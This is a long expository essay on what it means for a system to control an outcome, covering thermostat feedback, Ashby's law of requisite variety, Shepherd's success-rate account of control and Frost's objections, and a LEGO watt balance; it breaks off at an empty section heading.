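# When a System Controls an Outcome: Range of Conditions, Precision and Acting for Reasons

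## What it means for a system to control an outcome

A system controls an outcome when it brings some state of affairs to a particular value, or keeps it there, despite changes that would otherwise move it. A room thermostat, the standard example, keeps a room within a degree or two of a chosen temperature through frost, mild spells, open doors and visitors. A good calibration bath in a measurement laboratory is far more precise. It keeps a tank of water within a few thousandths of a degree of a chosen temperature, but only indoors, in air that hardly changes, with the lid on and the stirrer running.

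The thermostat is less precise than the bath but works across a wider range of conditions. Engineers would call both controllers. What makes them controllers, and how much the range of conditions matters, are questions for the philosophy of action as well as for engineering, because control over outcomes is a large part of what people mean when they say that someone, or lately some artificial agent, did something on purpose.

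The controlled outcome is the state of affairs that a system controls, under a description such as "the temperature of the room". The environment is everything outside the system that can affect that outcome. A disturbance is a change in the environment that would move the outcome if the system did not respond.

### Causing, influencing and controlling

Sunlight, the people in a room and an oven next door can all warm the room, but none of them controls its temperature. The sun, for example, shines just as hard when the room is already too hot. These things influence the temperature, which means they make a difference to it without steering it towards a particular value. Influence can be very strong. Somebody who props the front door open on a January night may affect the hall's temperature more than the heating does, but how cold the hall gets depends on the wind and the hour rather than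 on a temperature the person was aiming for.

In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, a lecture on free will, Dennett (2019) used ballistic trajectories and remote control to distinguish causation from control. A cannon causes its ball to land where it does, but it cannot correct the ball's path if a gust blows it off course. The gunner chose the aim, and so had some control until firing. A drone pilot can correct for the gust during flight. Dennett pointed out that such corrections depend on a steady supply of information about what the last push of the joystick did.

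In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett says that A controls B if and only if A can put B into "whichever" state A wants, out of the "normal range" of states open to B. If A wants B to be in a state that B could be in, but cannot bring it about, A's control is incomplete "to that extent". *Extended Control Systems* (Gentry 2020) quotes this definition in full and builds on it an account of control in artefacts.

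The important word is "whichever". The sun can bring a room to 25 °C, but it doesn't control the temperature, because nobody can choose 21 °C instead and get that from the sun. The phrase "normal range" means that a heating system can control a bedroom's temperature without being able to raise it to 400 °C. The phrase "to that extent" makes control a matter of degree, so a heating system that can reach every temperature up to 19 °C and none above it has partial control.

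Dennett did not restrict "wants" to human desires, so the word need not exclude thermostats. Gentry prefers to speak of goal-states, where A has the goal that B move into a certain state. For a thermostat, that state is the set point, the temperature to which somebody has turned the dial. This leaves open whether the thermostat has an aim of its own. Gentry's example is a camera with autofocus. The autofocus mechanism controls the lens because it drives the lens into whatever position brings the subject into focus, and the photographer controls the mechanism by switching it on. A house with central heating has the same two layers. The occupant controls the set point and the thermostat controls the temperature, and both claims can be true at once.

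Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) give a similar definition in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They wanted to know what people fear losing when they fear losing control to AI, and found that much of the literature never defines the term. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goal must also not be a foregone conclusion. Someone whose goal is for the sun to rise tomorrow will get what they want, but they don't control the sunrise, because it will happen whatever anyone does. Luck doesn't count either, since nobody can reliably win a fair lottery. Both conditions seem right, and Dennett's wording leaves them implicit.

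Defining control as A's ability to drive B into a wanted state also leaves the environment implicit, because it omits the conditions under which A can do so. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* (Cziko, 2000) gives a technical definition that includes the environment. To control a variable is to keep it at or near a specified value, or a specified pattern of values, despite disturbances. Most of what follows depends on how wide a range of disturbances the system must withstand.

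### The feedback loop

The usual way of meeting disturbances is a feedback loop. In a heated room it runs as follows.

1. A sensor, here a thermometer on the wall, measures the temperature of the room.
2. A comparator subtracts the reading from the set point. The difference is the error: if the set point is 20 °C and the reading is 18 °C, the error is 2 degrees.
3. The error determines what the heater does. In the simplest household models it only switches the heater on or off. In a proportional controller, which is easier to reason about, a larger error brings more heat.
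4. The heat warms the room, against whatever the weather is doing to cool it.
5. The thermometer measures the new temperature, and the cycle begins again with a smaller error.

Engineers call this negative feedback because the action reduces the error that triggered it. If an installer crossed the wires so that the heater came on when the room was too warm, the error would grow until the room was as hot as the heater could make it.

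The parts named here are roles, and a single object can fill several of them. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956), which set out the general theory of regulation, describes a gas-heated incubator in which a capsule swells as the temperature rises and so reduces the gas flame. The capsule serves as thermometer, comparator and valve.

A system arranged this way needs no information about the disturbances themselves. Cziko's example is the cruise control of a car, which measures only speed and has no instrument for detecting a hill, a headwind, a newly attached trailer or a leaking tyre. Each of these disturbances slows the car, and the cruise control corrects for all of them by supplying more fuel. A designer therefore does not have to list in advance everything that might go wrong, which is a large part of why feedback is so widespread.

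Another consequence is that a system of this kind controls only what it senses. Cruise control keeps a car's speed steady by varying its fuel consumption, so the driver can predict how long a journey will take but not how much fuel it will use. A thermostat likewise keeps a house's temperature steady while the gas bill varies. More precisely, it keeps the temperature steady at the thermometer, so a lamp left burning just beneath it will leave the far corner of the room cold. William Powers, the engineer who applied this kind of analysis to human and animal behaviour, proposed distinguishing the controlled outcome from the side effects by disturbing the suspected variable and seeing whether anything resists the change. If someone opens a window, the heating works harder until the temperature at the thermometer has nearly recovered, but nothing similar counteracts a change in the gas bill.

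A regulator that works from errors has to let small errors occur in order to prevent large ones, because it can respond to a disturbance only once the outcome has begun to change. In Ashby's example, someone brings a cold flask to put in a water-bath with a thermostat, and the thermostat receives no information about the flask until the water begins to cool. Ashby concluded that a regulator of this kind cannot be perfect, because the better it keeps the outcome constant, the more it blocks the only channel through which information about disturbances can reach it.

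Besides using feedback from the outcome, a system can regulate by responding to the disturbance itself. A mouse runs at the sight of a cat, before it is injured, and a person may start to shiver just from seeing snow. If a system detects a disturbance early enough, it can in principle cancel it completely. This method has a weakness, which is easiest to see in a numerical example.

### A worked example

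The example is a construction, with round figures that describe no actual house. A room loses heat at a rate of 150 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outdoors. Its thermostat has a set point of 20 °C, and its heater gives 1,350 watts for every degree by which the room falls short of that, up to a maximum of 3,000 watts. Write T for the temperature of the room and O for the temperature outdoors. The room settles where the heat coming in equals the heat going out:

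1,350 × (20 − T) = 150 × (T − O), which gives T = 18 + 0.1 × O.

The room settles at 18 °C when it is 0 °C outdoors, and at 19 °C when it is 10 °C outdoors. An identical room next door has a heater with no thermostat, which gives a constant 2,700 watts. That room always settles 18 degrees above the outdoor temperature, so it is 18 °C inside when it is 0 °C outdoors, and 28 °C when it is 10 °C outdoors.

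On the freezing day, both rooms are at 18 °C and both heaters give 2,700 watts, so nobody could tell the rooms apart with a thermometer or an electricity meter. When the outside temperature rises from 0 °C to 10 °C, each room's heat loss falls from 2,700 watts to 1,200. Each heater now supplies 1,500 watts more than its room loses, so both rooms begin to warm. By 18.5 °C, the thermostat has cut its heater to 2,025 watts, while its room loses 1,275. At 19 °C, the heater gives 1,350 watts, which equals the room's heat loss, and the warming stops. The fixed heater still gives 2,700 watts, so its room keeps warming until it loses that much, at 28 °C.

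| Outdoors | Output with thermostat | Room with thermostat | Room with fixed 2,700 W heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 °C | 3,000 W | 0 °C | −2 °C |
| −10 °C | 3,000 W | 10 °C | 8 °C |
| 0 °C | 2,700 W | 18 °C | 18 °C |
| 10 °C | 1,350 W | 19 °C | 28 °C |
| 20 °C | 0 W | 20 °C | 38 °C |
| 30 °C | 0 W | 30 °C | 48 °C |

Between 0 °C and 20 °C outdoors, a ten-degree change outdoors changes the temperature of the room with the thermostat by one degree. The heater's response is nine times as steep as the heat loss (1,350 against 150 watts per degree), and the loop divides disturbances by one plus that ratio, which is ten. A steeper response would keep the room closer to its target temperature, but if it is too steep, delays in the loop can make the temperature overshoot and swing.

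Ashby proposed judging a regulator by how little can be learned about the disturbances from the outcome. If two water-baths go through the same day of draughts and cold flasks, the better one has the temperature record from which less can be learned about those disturbances. By that standard the fixed heater does not regulate at all, because its room is always 18 degrees warmer than the street, and anyone who knows the room's temperature can work out the street's.

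The room with the thermostat never reaches 20 °C in cold weather, because the heater supplies 2,700 watts only when the error reaches 2 degrees. Engineers can remove this persistent gap by having the controller add up the error over time and respond to the total. Ashby's point still holds, because the total starts to grow only after an error has occurred.

A third device is a heater that uses a thermometer on the outside wall and gives exactly 150 watts for each degree by which the outdoor air is below 20 °C. When the outdoor temperature is between 0 °C and 20 °C, it holds the room at exactly 20 °C, which is better than the thermostat does. Then five guests arrive on a day when it is 10 °C outside, and together they give off 500 watts. The outdoor reading doesn't change, so the heater's output doesn't either, and the room warms from 20 °C to 23.3 °C. With the thermostat, the room warms only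 from 19 °C to 19.3 °C. A device that measures a disturbance directly can compensate for it perfectly, but it doesn't compensate for disturbances its designer didn't anticipate.

The thermostat can control the room's temperature only within a limited range of outdoor temperatures. When the outdoor temperature falls to about −2.2 °C, the heater is at its full 3,000 watts and the room is at about 17.8 °C. In colder weather, the room stays 20 degrees above the outdoor air and cools with it degree for degree, so that at −10 °C outside it is 10 °C inside. The thermostat's heater then works as a fixed heater, slightly more powerful than the neighbour's. Above 20 °C outdoors, the heater is off, and since it cannot cool the room, the room warms with the weather.

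The same limits apply to Dennett's "whichever". On the freezing day, turning the dial down to 15 °C brings the room to 13.5 °C, and turning it up to 22 °C brings it to 19.8 °C. Turning it past about 22.2 °C has no further effect, and the room stays at 20 °C. The occupant can therefore bring the room to any temperature from 0 °C to 20 °C that day. When it is 15 °C outside, the range is 15 °C to 35 °C. Which states A can drive B into thus depends on outside conditions as well as on A and B.

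### Requisite variety and the operating range

A better-engineered heater would have different limits, but Ashby gave a general argument that some limit always remains. He presented it as a game.

Two players have a table of letters in front of them. D, for disturbance, picks a row. R, for regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The letter where the row and column cross is the outcome, and R wins if it is the target letter.

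| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | b | a | c |
| **2** | a | c | b |
| **3** | c | b | a |

If the target is a, R wins every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R could also force b every time, or c. Ashby used this to connect regulation with control. If a third party names the target letter and R obeys, R's ability to cancel whatever D does gives the third party complete control of the outcome. This is the same condition as Dennett's, reached by starting from regulation. The occupant can have whichever temperature she likes only to the extent that the heating can cancel the effects of the weather.

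Ashby restricts attention to tables in which no letter occurs twice in the same column. If R always makes the same move in such a table, every change in D's move changes the outcome, so R must vary its own moves to keep the outcome the same. A letter can occur at most c times in a table with c columns. If there are r rows, R must answer each of them, and its answers must produce at least r/c different letters. Giving D more rows raises this minimum if the number of columns stays the same. With nine rows and three columns, R cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below three.

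Ashby called the number of distinct possibilities in a set its variety, and usually measured it by its logarithm, which turns the division into a subtraction:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of the regulator's responses.

This is the law of requisite variety. In Ashby's slogan, "variety can destroy variety", and nothing else the regulator does can. He noted that the law doesn't depend on experiment and that no new device will overturn it, because it concerns the ways one can arrange letters in a rectangle.

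The heated room meets the condition on the table, because with the heater held at any one setting, each outdoor temperature gives a different room temperature. Suppose the heater has 21 settings, from 0 to 3,000 watts in steps of 150, and each step warms the room by one more degree above the outdoor air. Suppose also that the outdoor temperature can be any whole number of degrees from −20 °C to 20 °C, which gives 41 possibilities. Since 41 divided by 21 is a little under two, even a regulator with perfect information about the weather can limit the room to no fewer than two temperatures. It can achieve two, 0 °C and 20 °C. A regulator that always aims for 20 °C will succeed when the outdoor temperature is 0 °C or higher, and will fall short by one degree for each degree below that.

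So the law sets a minimum on how much outcomes vary, and a system may do much worse than that minimum. Having more responses doesn't always help. A heater with a thousand settings between 0 and 3,000 watts has far more responses than one with 21, but when it is −10 °C outside, its room is still at 10 °C. The heater's power and the room's heat loss determine the temperature at which control fails, −2.2 °C in the example. The law implies only that there is such a limit. Any real controller can make only so many distinguishable responses, and the environment can nearly always vary in more ways than that. Unless something else absorbs the excess variation, the outcome varies too.

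Something other than the controller often absorbs part of the variety in the disturbances. A tortoise's shell, for example, reduces many different bites and knocks to much the same negligible pressure on the tissue beneath, without the tortoise doing anything. Ashby allowed for this by subtracting a further term, which *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online reference entry, calls buffering. In a house, heavy masonry buffers short draughts of many different lengths, so the heating has fewer disturbances to deal with. Buffering widens the range of conditions that a system can survive, but it has limits, as the heater does.

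A system's operating range is the set of conditions under which it keeps its outcome within a stated tolerance. The tolerance is essential to the definition, as the example of the two rooms shows.

| Required room temperature | Outdoor range with thermostat | Outdoor range with fixed heater |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 to 20.5 °C | 15 to 20.5 °C | 1.5 to 2.5 °C |
| 18 to 20 °C | 0 to 20 °C | 0 to 2 °C |
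| 15 to 22 °C | −5 to 22 °C | −3 to 4 °C |

Saying only that a system controls an outcome leaves out how precisely it does so and in what range of conditions. For a given system, the two trade off. A thermostat, for example, can hold a room closer to its set temperature only over a narrower range of weather.

Power is only one of the things that limit the range of conditions in which a system controls an outcome. Ashby classifies the failures by where the flow of information is restricted. A driver behind a rain-covered windscreen can steer but sees too little, while a helmsman with a stuck rudder may see the rocks clearly but be unable to steer. Time can also limit the range. A buyer might require a water-bath to usually stay between 36 °C and 37 °C, and also to return there within a minute of being knocked ten degrees off. A bath that meets the first requirement across a wide range of conditions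 may meet both in very few.

By these definitions, the fixed heater also has an operating range. It keeps its room between 18 °C and 20 °C whenever the outdoor temperature is between 0 °C and 2 °C, without responding to anything. The calibration bath also works only in a narrow range of conditions, but it corrects its errors within that range. Every controller has limits, so having limits cannot be what disqualifies the fixed heater. It remains to explain the difference between controlling an outcome, controlling it only in narrow conditions, and having a setting that happens to suit the weather.

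## Control as success across possible circumstances

On a freezing day, the thermostat and the fixed heater differ only in what they would do in other weather. Shepherd built a general account of control on such comparisons in *The contours of control* (2013) and revised it in his book *The Shape of Agency* (2021). He writes about the control that agents such as people have over what they do, but his central idea, counting successes across possible circumstances, also applies to heaters.

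### A home run with eyes shut

Shepherd's main example is Frankie, a baseball player who bats very poorly. When his coach puts the ball on a stand in practice, he hits the stand more often than the ball, and he has never hit a home run. Then a film convinces him that he only needs to believe in himself. In his next game he shuts his eyes, intends to swing hard and hit a home run, and does exactly that, with the ball landing just beyond the fence.

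Frankie intended to hit a home run, and his intention caused the swing that produced it. Shepherd grants that, in those exact circumstances, Frankie had the power to hit one. But Frankie didn't control where the ball went. At most, he had some degree of control over the swing.

When a success looks lucky, people want to know whether the person could do it again. Shepherd tests this by keeping Frankie's intention the same and slightly changing other things, such as making the pitch one mile per hour faster or an inch lower, or Frankie's muscles a little more tired. In nearly all of these cases, Frankie misses. A good batter would adjust to many of the changes and still hit the ball well.

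The test concerns what would happen if the circumstances were different, so these repetitions don't have to take place. Someone can therefore control an outcome on their first attempt, as long as they would also have succeeded in enough similar circumstances.

### Possessing control

The reference set is the set of actual and possible circumstances across which one counts a system's successes. The system's success rate is the share of those circumstances in which it reaches its target within a stated tolerance. An aim is a state of the system that represents an outcome as one to bring about. Shepherd calls such a state an "intention" in the paper and uses the broader term "plan-state" in the book.

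He defines an agent's degree of control over reaching a target as its success rate across a large and well-selected reference set. In every member of the set, the agent must have the aim, and the aim must help cause what the agent does.

Shepherd illustrates this with a darts player called Bill, who aims at the bullseye in 100 different circumstances. He hits it 11 times, lands within one inch of it 46 times, and lands within five inches 82 times. His success rate is therefore 0.11, 0.46 or 0.82, depending on how close a throw must land to count as a success. None of these rates is a better measure of Bill's real degree of control than the others.

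On this definition, control doesn't have to be perfect. The best free-throw shooters in basketball still miss 5 to 10 percent of the time in games, and Shepherd points out that if control had to be infallible, nobody would have any. *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility* starts from the similar assumption that one golfer's ability to hole a putt can be more fallible than another's.

The same count applies to the two heated rooms. Suppose the target is a room temperature between 18 °C and 20 °C, and the reference set contains the 41 whole-degree outdoor temperatures from −20 °C to 20 °C. The thermostat succeeds in 21 of them, or 51%. The fixed heater succeeds in 3, or 7%. But if the set contains only outdoor temperatures of 0, 1 and 2 °C, both succeed in all three.

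Control requires more than a success rate. The fixed heater has no set point, so nothing in it serves as an aim. In *A Control Theory of Action*, Kelley explicitly requires an aim and the right kind of explanation of the behaviour, in addition to a condition about other possible circumstances.

Shepherd also uses the reference set to separate an agent's strengths from its weaknesses. An amateur darts player may do well at his own pub with his own darts, but badly elsewhere because he gets distracted. A professional does well in any pub and with most brands of darts. Shepherd calls control "narrow" when he measures it with the surroundings held constant, so that only the agent's own state varies from one throw to the next, and "wide" when the surroundings vary.

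Shepherd also distinguishes "cold" control from "hot" control, which an agent needs when its desires or fears interfere with what it is trying to do. Nic, a basketball player who makes 91% of his free throws, has to make one with no time left and his team a point behind. The crowd is screaming, he has missed his last three, and he misses again. Nic needed the ability to calm his nerves and shoot as he normally does, and Shepherd doesn't think he missed for lack of motivation. His success rate in a quiet gym wouldn't show whether he had that ability.

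### Exercising control on one occasion

A skilled player can trip and still score by accident, so possessing control over an outcome is not enough to make a particular success an exercise of that control. The 2013 paper sets three conditions for exercising control to a given degree on a given occasion:

1. Match: what the agent does matches its intention to at least that degree.
2. Normal range: the performance falls within the range that is normal for the agent across the reference set.
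3. Normal pathway: the chain of causes that produced the performance is among those normally responsible for the agent's successes at that level.

"Normal" is a statistical term here. Frankie's home run matches his intention perfectly, but home runs are far outside his normal range. The pathway condition deals with a different kind of case, which philosophers call deviant causation. A good golfer who aims at the fairway usually reaches it, so a ball that lands there is within her normal range. But if it got there by ricocheting off a tree, she didn't control its landing there.

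The book keeps this structure but adds that the plan must be among the causes of the behaviour, which the paper had left implicit. It also requires the pathway to lead to that level of success often enough when the agent takes it. This wording is stricter. If Frankie were to hit a few more home runs in his life, all of them would probably come from wild swings, so a wild swing would be the normal pathway to his successes even though it hardly ever leads to a home run.

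A successful attempt therefore need not involve more control than a failed one. Shepherd imagines Becky, a basketball player who wants the ball to drop through the hoop without touching the rim. One shot hits the back of the rim, takes an odd bounce, grazes the top of the backboard and falls in. Another is much closer to what she intended, but it touches the rim a few times and comes out. Shepherd denies that Becky exercised more control over the shot that went in, because it went in thanks to an odd bounce.

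Shepherd says the same about chance differences too small to trace. Dwight makes half his free throws. Suppose he makes one and misses the next, and nothing relevant differs in how he produced them. Shepherd thinks the difference is noise, so Dwight exercised the same degree of control both times. Shepherd concludes that we should usually give the degree of control someone exercised as a range rather than an exact number.

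A high success rate can also be very easy to achieve. Shepherd's example is an angel balanced on the head of a pin, whose intentions produce random movements. Any movement will make it fall, so if it intends to fall and has no particular way of falling in mind, it will succeed every time. Shepherd accepts that this is a real success, by a reliable route, for a very simple plan. That seems reasonable if the outcome is described narrowly. The angel has control over falling but not over falling to the left, so its control is very incomplete by Dennett's standard.

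### Which circumstances belong in the set

This account's results depend on the reference set, and a badly chosen set can make them absurd. If we tighten the tolerance for the two heated rooms to between 19.5 °C and 20.5 °C, and consider only days when it is between 1.5 °C and 2.5 °C outdoors, the fixed heater succeeds every time, even though it responds to nothing. The thermostat never succeeds, because its room settles at about 18.2 °C.

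Shepherd says the set of circumstances should be large enough that adding more makes no real difference to the result. For instance, we could learn almost nothing about how lucky Frankie was from a set containing only his home run and one of his misses. Shepherd also says that whoever chooses the set should specify what stays fixed, what varies and, where it matters, how far it varies and how probable each variation is.

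Making the set larger isn't enough to solve the problem with the heaters. It could contain thousands of slightly different days between 1.5 °C and 2.5 °C, and the outdoor temperature, which the heating is supposed to counteract, would still hardly vary. Shepherd's rules have to exclude such a set because it leaves out the variation that matters. This still leaves several reasonable ways of choosing a set.

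One option is to use the conditions that are normal for the system. Shepherd thinks that everyday comparisons often assume something like this, as when people say that one darts player has more control than another. But normal conditions can be so easy that success in them is no test of control. If the fixed heater is in a cellar where the surroundings stay at 2 °C all year, it will hold the room at exactly 20 °C in every condition that is normal for it.

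Another option is to use the conditions that the system was built for. This suits the calibration bath, because buyers can hold its makers to what they promised without faulting them if it fails in a gale, which they never said it would withstand. However, a manufacturer could raise a device's success rate just by promising less. This option also can't be applied to Frankie or a mouse, because nobody wrote a specification for either.

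A user will often care most about how the system performs in the conditions it will probably meet. Weighting each condition by its probability gives a success rate that forecasts how often the system will work. This rate can change even if the system doesn't, for example when its owner moves to a windier town. It also gives very little weight to rare conditions, however much damage a failure in them would do.

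When a single failure would be intolerable, it makes more sense to judge a system by how it performs in the worst conditions it could meet. Those conditions need a limit, because every system would score zero if they could be arbitrarily bad. No thermostat can keep a burning house at 20 °C, for instance. The limit might be the worst conditions in the specification or the worst that have a realistic chance of occurring.

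Including every possible circumstance to avoid the choice does not help either. Shepherd discusses the philosophers Manley and Wasserman's theory of dispositions, such as fragility, which allows sets of any situations at all. He replies that someone's control over their decisions does not depend on whether they could still decide things after the death of the last black hole.

Manley and Wasserman themselves describe a case that shows the difficulty. Humans can't break a certain object, but giants can break it easily. A second object breaks under light pressure but withstands anything a giant can do, since giants can't press lightly. The two objects might break in the same proportion of possible cases, yet humans would call the second one fragile and giants the first. Manley and Wasserman weight the cases differently depending on who is talking. Shepherd thinks it reasonable to say that neither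 object is more fragile overall, and that each is fragile in certain circumstances.

### Two devices

A constructed example, with invented figures, shows how much the choice can matter. Two devices are both meant to hold a camera level on a boat. Device A succeeds in 99% of calm conditions but only 10% of rough ones. Device B succeeds in 80% of both. If c is the share of the reference set that is calm, their overall success rates are:

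A = 0.99 × c + 0.10 × (1 − c) = 0.10 + 0.89 × c

B = 0.80

| Share of conditions that are calm | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 80% |
| 95% | about 95% | 80% |
| about 79% | about 80% | 80% |
| 50% | about 55% | 80% |
| 0% | 10% | 80% |

The devices have equal success rates when 0.10 + 0.89 × c = 0.80, which gives c = 0.70 / 0.89, or about 79%. If more of the conditions are calm, A has the higher success rate, and if fewer are, B does.

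Each way of choosing the set corresponds to a row of the table. If the makers of A designed it only for calm water, it succeeds 99% of the time in the conditions it was built for. An owner who sails on a sheltered lake, where it is calm 95% of the time, should also prefer A. On a stretch of coast where half the days are rough, B is much better. Someone who judges each device by the worse of the two conditions will compare A's 10% with B's 80%.

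One could also count kinds of conditions and ignore how often they occur. Shepherd quotes the philosopher Barbara Vetter, who holds that an object that breaks in a greater variety of circumstances is more fragile than one that breaks in only one precisely defined kind. If we apply her idea to control, B looks better even on the lake, because it works fairly well in both kinds of water. But this depends on how one divides conditions into kinds. Someone who distinguished ten kinds of calm water and one kind of rough water would favour A again.

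The 10% for rough conditions may itself be an average. Suppose that one rough day in five is choppy and the rest are stormy, and that A succeeds on half of the choppy days and none of the stormy ones, which gives 10%. On a coast where half of the rough days were choppy, the same device would succeed on 25% of rough days. So knowing the proportions of calm and rough days isn't enough. One needs to keep dividing the conditions until further divisions make no difference to the result.

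### Whether control depends on who is judging

In the table, A has more control than B in some rows and less in others, and which row matters depends on the interests of the person asking. Shepherd admits that the choice of a reference set depends partly on "theoretical interests" and partly on features of the case, such as the agent's plan and constitution. Control might therefore seem to be a matter of opinion.

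In one sense, control doesn't depend on anyone's interests, because they don't affect how often a system succeeds once the aim, the tolerance and the set of circumstances are fixed. People who disagree about which device to buy can agree on all the figures in the table. Shepherd compares control with causal powers, borrowing the philosopher Rae Langton's point that a power can belong to a thing itself even though nobody can describe the power without mentioning other things.

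Shepherd also denies that an agent has one basic level of control that a big enough set of circumstances would reveal. Suppose somebody's success rate is 0.8 across one well-chosen set, 0.7 across another and 0.26 across a third. Combining the sets into a single figure would usually hide the reasons for the differences, which might be tiredness in one set and anxiety in another. He therefore describes the control an agent possesses as something like a histogram with many dimensions. For the two devices, the histogram would have at least four entries: 99%, 10%, 80% and 80%.

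This seems to be the right answer for comparisons like that between A and B, where asking which has more control is an incomplete question unless we say in what conditions. But the relativity has limits. If one system does at least as well as another in every condition that anyone cares about, and better in some, no weighting of the conditions can rank it lower. A professional darts player who beats an amateur in every pub, tired or rested, nervous or calm, has more control over his darts. Shepherd's view that such everyday comparisons don't refer to anything precise is too pessimistic about cases this clear.

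In Frost, Paul and Shepherd (2021), *APA Author meets critics for Joshua Shepherd, The Shape of Agency*, Kim Frost raised a related objection. Frost reads Shepherd's definition as making control a measurement taken from a causal model, which theorists build to suit their interests. But something in the agent must explain the distribution of success rates. Shepherd had already said in the book that control, in any given case, is whatever package of causal properties is sufficient to produce those success rates. In reply to Frost, he agreed that his account of control is fairly formal and leaves a theorist a lot of room to choose what to examine. He denied that he was offering only causal models, and said that he wanted to improve the understanding of agency as well as help with prediction.

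The dependence on interests is harder to accept for a single event. Either Frankie controlled his home run or he didn't, and it would be odd if the answer changed with the purposes of the person asking. Shepherd illustrates the difficulty with Tormund, who is both anxious and well rested. Tormund usually does badly across circumstances that keep his anxiety fixed, but usually does well across those that keep his rest fixed. If he now succeeds, the success looks like a fluke relative to the first set of circumstances and normal relative to the second.

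Shepherd thinks neither set will do. To judge what happened on one occasion, he argues, one has to start from the actual circumstances, including everything relevant about them (here both the anxiety and the rest), and then ask how circumstances of that type might have varied. He calls the result a comprehensive set. The facts of the occasion determine where the set starts, which removes much of the freedom to choose, but somebody still has to decide which circumstances are of the same type. Frost found this part of the book hard to follow, and suspected that people who build such models already rely on their sense of which successes were flukes.

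In *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, Kikkert distinguishes exercising an ability from having it. Exercising an ability requires local control, which separates it from lucky success. Having the ability also involves being able to do the thing across a variety of circumstances. To tell whether Frankie was lucky, we should look at pitches very like the one he hit, but to tell how widely a good batter's control extends, we should also look at other pitchers, other grounds and bad light. A success may therefore not be lucky even if the agent would have failed in almost all less similar circumstances.

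### Frost's objection from clumsy successes

Later in the book, Shepherd claims that doing something intentionally requires exercising a sufficient degree of control. Frost thinks this is probably false and takes a counterexample from Shepherd's own life. In the last game of his school basketball career, Shepherd's team was a point ahead with little time left. An opponent jumped with his back to the basket and the ball down by his thigh, and flipped it upwards. The ball landed on the rim with a strange spin and crawled in. Shepherd says the player did not make the shot intentionally.

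Frost agrees that the player had very little control over the shot. If he had tried repeatedly from the same position, he would have missed far more often than he scored. But he knew where the basket was, wanted to score and threw the ball towards it, so it was no accident that the ball went that way. Frost contrasts this with buying a lottery ticket, and concludes that a clumsy and unrepeatable success can still be intentional.

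Shepherd could try to treat the shot as a rare success. In the book he discusses an agent who succeeds only 4% of the time, by the same route that leads to its failures. The agent does what it can to put itself in a position to succeed, and the rest is luck. Frost anticipated this answer and replied that it would conflict with Shepherd's description of the game. Shepherd had presented the shot as deviant causation, and Frost argued that rare successes of this sort are not deviant.

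Frost's other example is a would-be murderer with late-stage Parkinson's disease, who fires blindly and spasmodically into a dark room, hoping the victim is there. Hardly any such attempt would succeed. If this one does, Frost says, it is first-degree murder, and we might well want a theory of intentional action to count it as a paradigm case of intentional killing.

Frost then argues that the requirement of a "sufficient degree of control" is true but almost uninformative if it means only that the agent, and not something else such as an attack of nerves, was the main source of the result. If it means more than that, Frost argues, it wrongly excludes clumsy successes.

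Shepherd replied that he doesn't mean to exclude all of them. People can act clumsily while exercising some control, and in some cases intentional action may need only a little. But he does want to exclude successes that depend too heavily on luck. He still held that making the basket was not intentional, because the player had so little control over his behaviour under that description. He allowed that other aspects of what the player did could be intentional. Throwing the ball towards the basket is an obvious candidate.

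He was more willing to make concessions about the murderer. He doesn't think that moral judgments should guide a theory of intentional action, and he suggested that people may be fully responsible for some things they don't do intentionally. He also said that he wouldn't argue too hard over the word "intentional" and was open to a theory centred on agents' practical knowledge of what they are doing.

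The reply about the basketball shot is plausible, since "he threw it at the basket on purpose" and "he got it in by luck" can both be true. It works less well for the murderer. Saying that he intentionally fired the gun but didn't intentionally kill anyone leaves out what seems most important, that he was trying to kill someone and did. Moral responsibility doesn't fully explain the inclination to call the killing intentional, because many people are also inclined to say that a very bad archer who finally hits the target after a hundred attempts hit it intentionally, even though nothing moral is at stake.

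Frost's examples don't count against the success rate as a measure of control. They rely on the judgment that the player and the murderer had very little control, and Shepherd's measure explains why. If Frost is right, though, somebody can bring about a result on purpose with a success rate close to zero, so a low success rate doesn't show that an agent wasn't acting intentionally.

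## Precise control that holds only in narrow conditions

Frost's basketball player and murderer would almost never succeed again, whereas a precision instrument succeeds nearly every time, as long as someone has prepared the room for it. Many precision instruments don't control anything, so we have to set those aside before asking how much control this reliability amounts to.

### Measuring a quantity and holding it

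A thermometer in a water tank could measure the temperature to a thousandth of a degree without controlling it. In a thermostat, a thermometer contributes to control only because its reading determines what a heater does.

*A LEGO Watt Balance* (Chao, Schlamminger et al., 2014) contrasts the watt balance with the traditional equal-arm balance, which passively compares an unknown mass with a known one. A watt balance holds the object up by magnetic force and adjusts that force until it equals the object's weight. National laboratories use watt balances to measure mass extremely precisely. Chao and colleagues built a tabletop version out of LEGO for teaching.

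In the LEGO version, an object on the pan pulls down one arm of a beam. The arm blocks part of a laser's light, so a light sensor can measure how far the arm has moved. A computer program then changes the current in a coil that hangs beneath the pan in a magnet's field, until the beam returns to its weighing position. A person can also adjust the current by hand.

The upward force on the coil is B × L × I, where B is the strength of the magnetic field, L is the length of the wire and I is the current. When the beam is back in position, this force equals the object's weight, m × g, so the current reveals the mass. A current of 2.7 milliamperes gives about 0.1 newtons, roughly the weight of 10 grams. B and L are hard to measure directly, so the operator also moves the coil through the field at a known speed v and measures the voltage this produces, V = B × L × v. Combining the two equations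 removes B and L:

m = V × I / (g × v).

The balance therefore controls the position of its beam. The weight on the pan is the disturbance, and the current that cancels it provides the measurement. According to Chao and colleagues, the best watt balances measure a kilogram to within a few parts in a hundred million, while theirs measures a few grams to within 1%. These figures describe how well the balances measure mass, which they do not control.

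An instrument can keep controlling one quantity correctly while it measures another inaccurately. Many commercial laboratory balances also work by magnetic force. The manufacturer Shimadzu's guide *How Electronic Balances Work* describes a balance that is adjusted perfectly in Tokyo and then moved to Kagoshima, about 1,000 kilometres to the southwest. It now shows a 1 kg weight as 999.70 g, because gravity is slightly weaker there. The magnet still supports the pan as it should, but the balance converts force into mass using the strength of gravity in Tokyo.

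### A bath and its rated conditions

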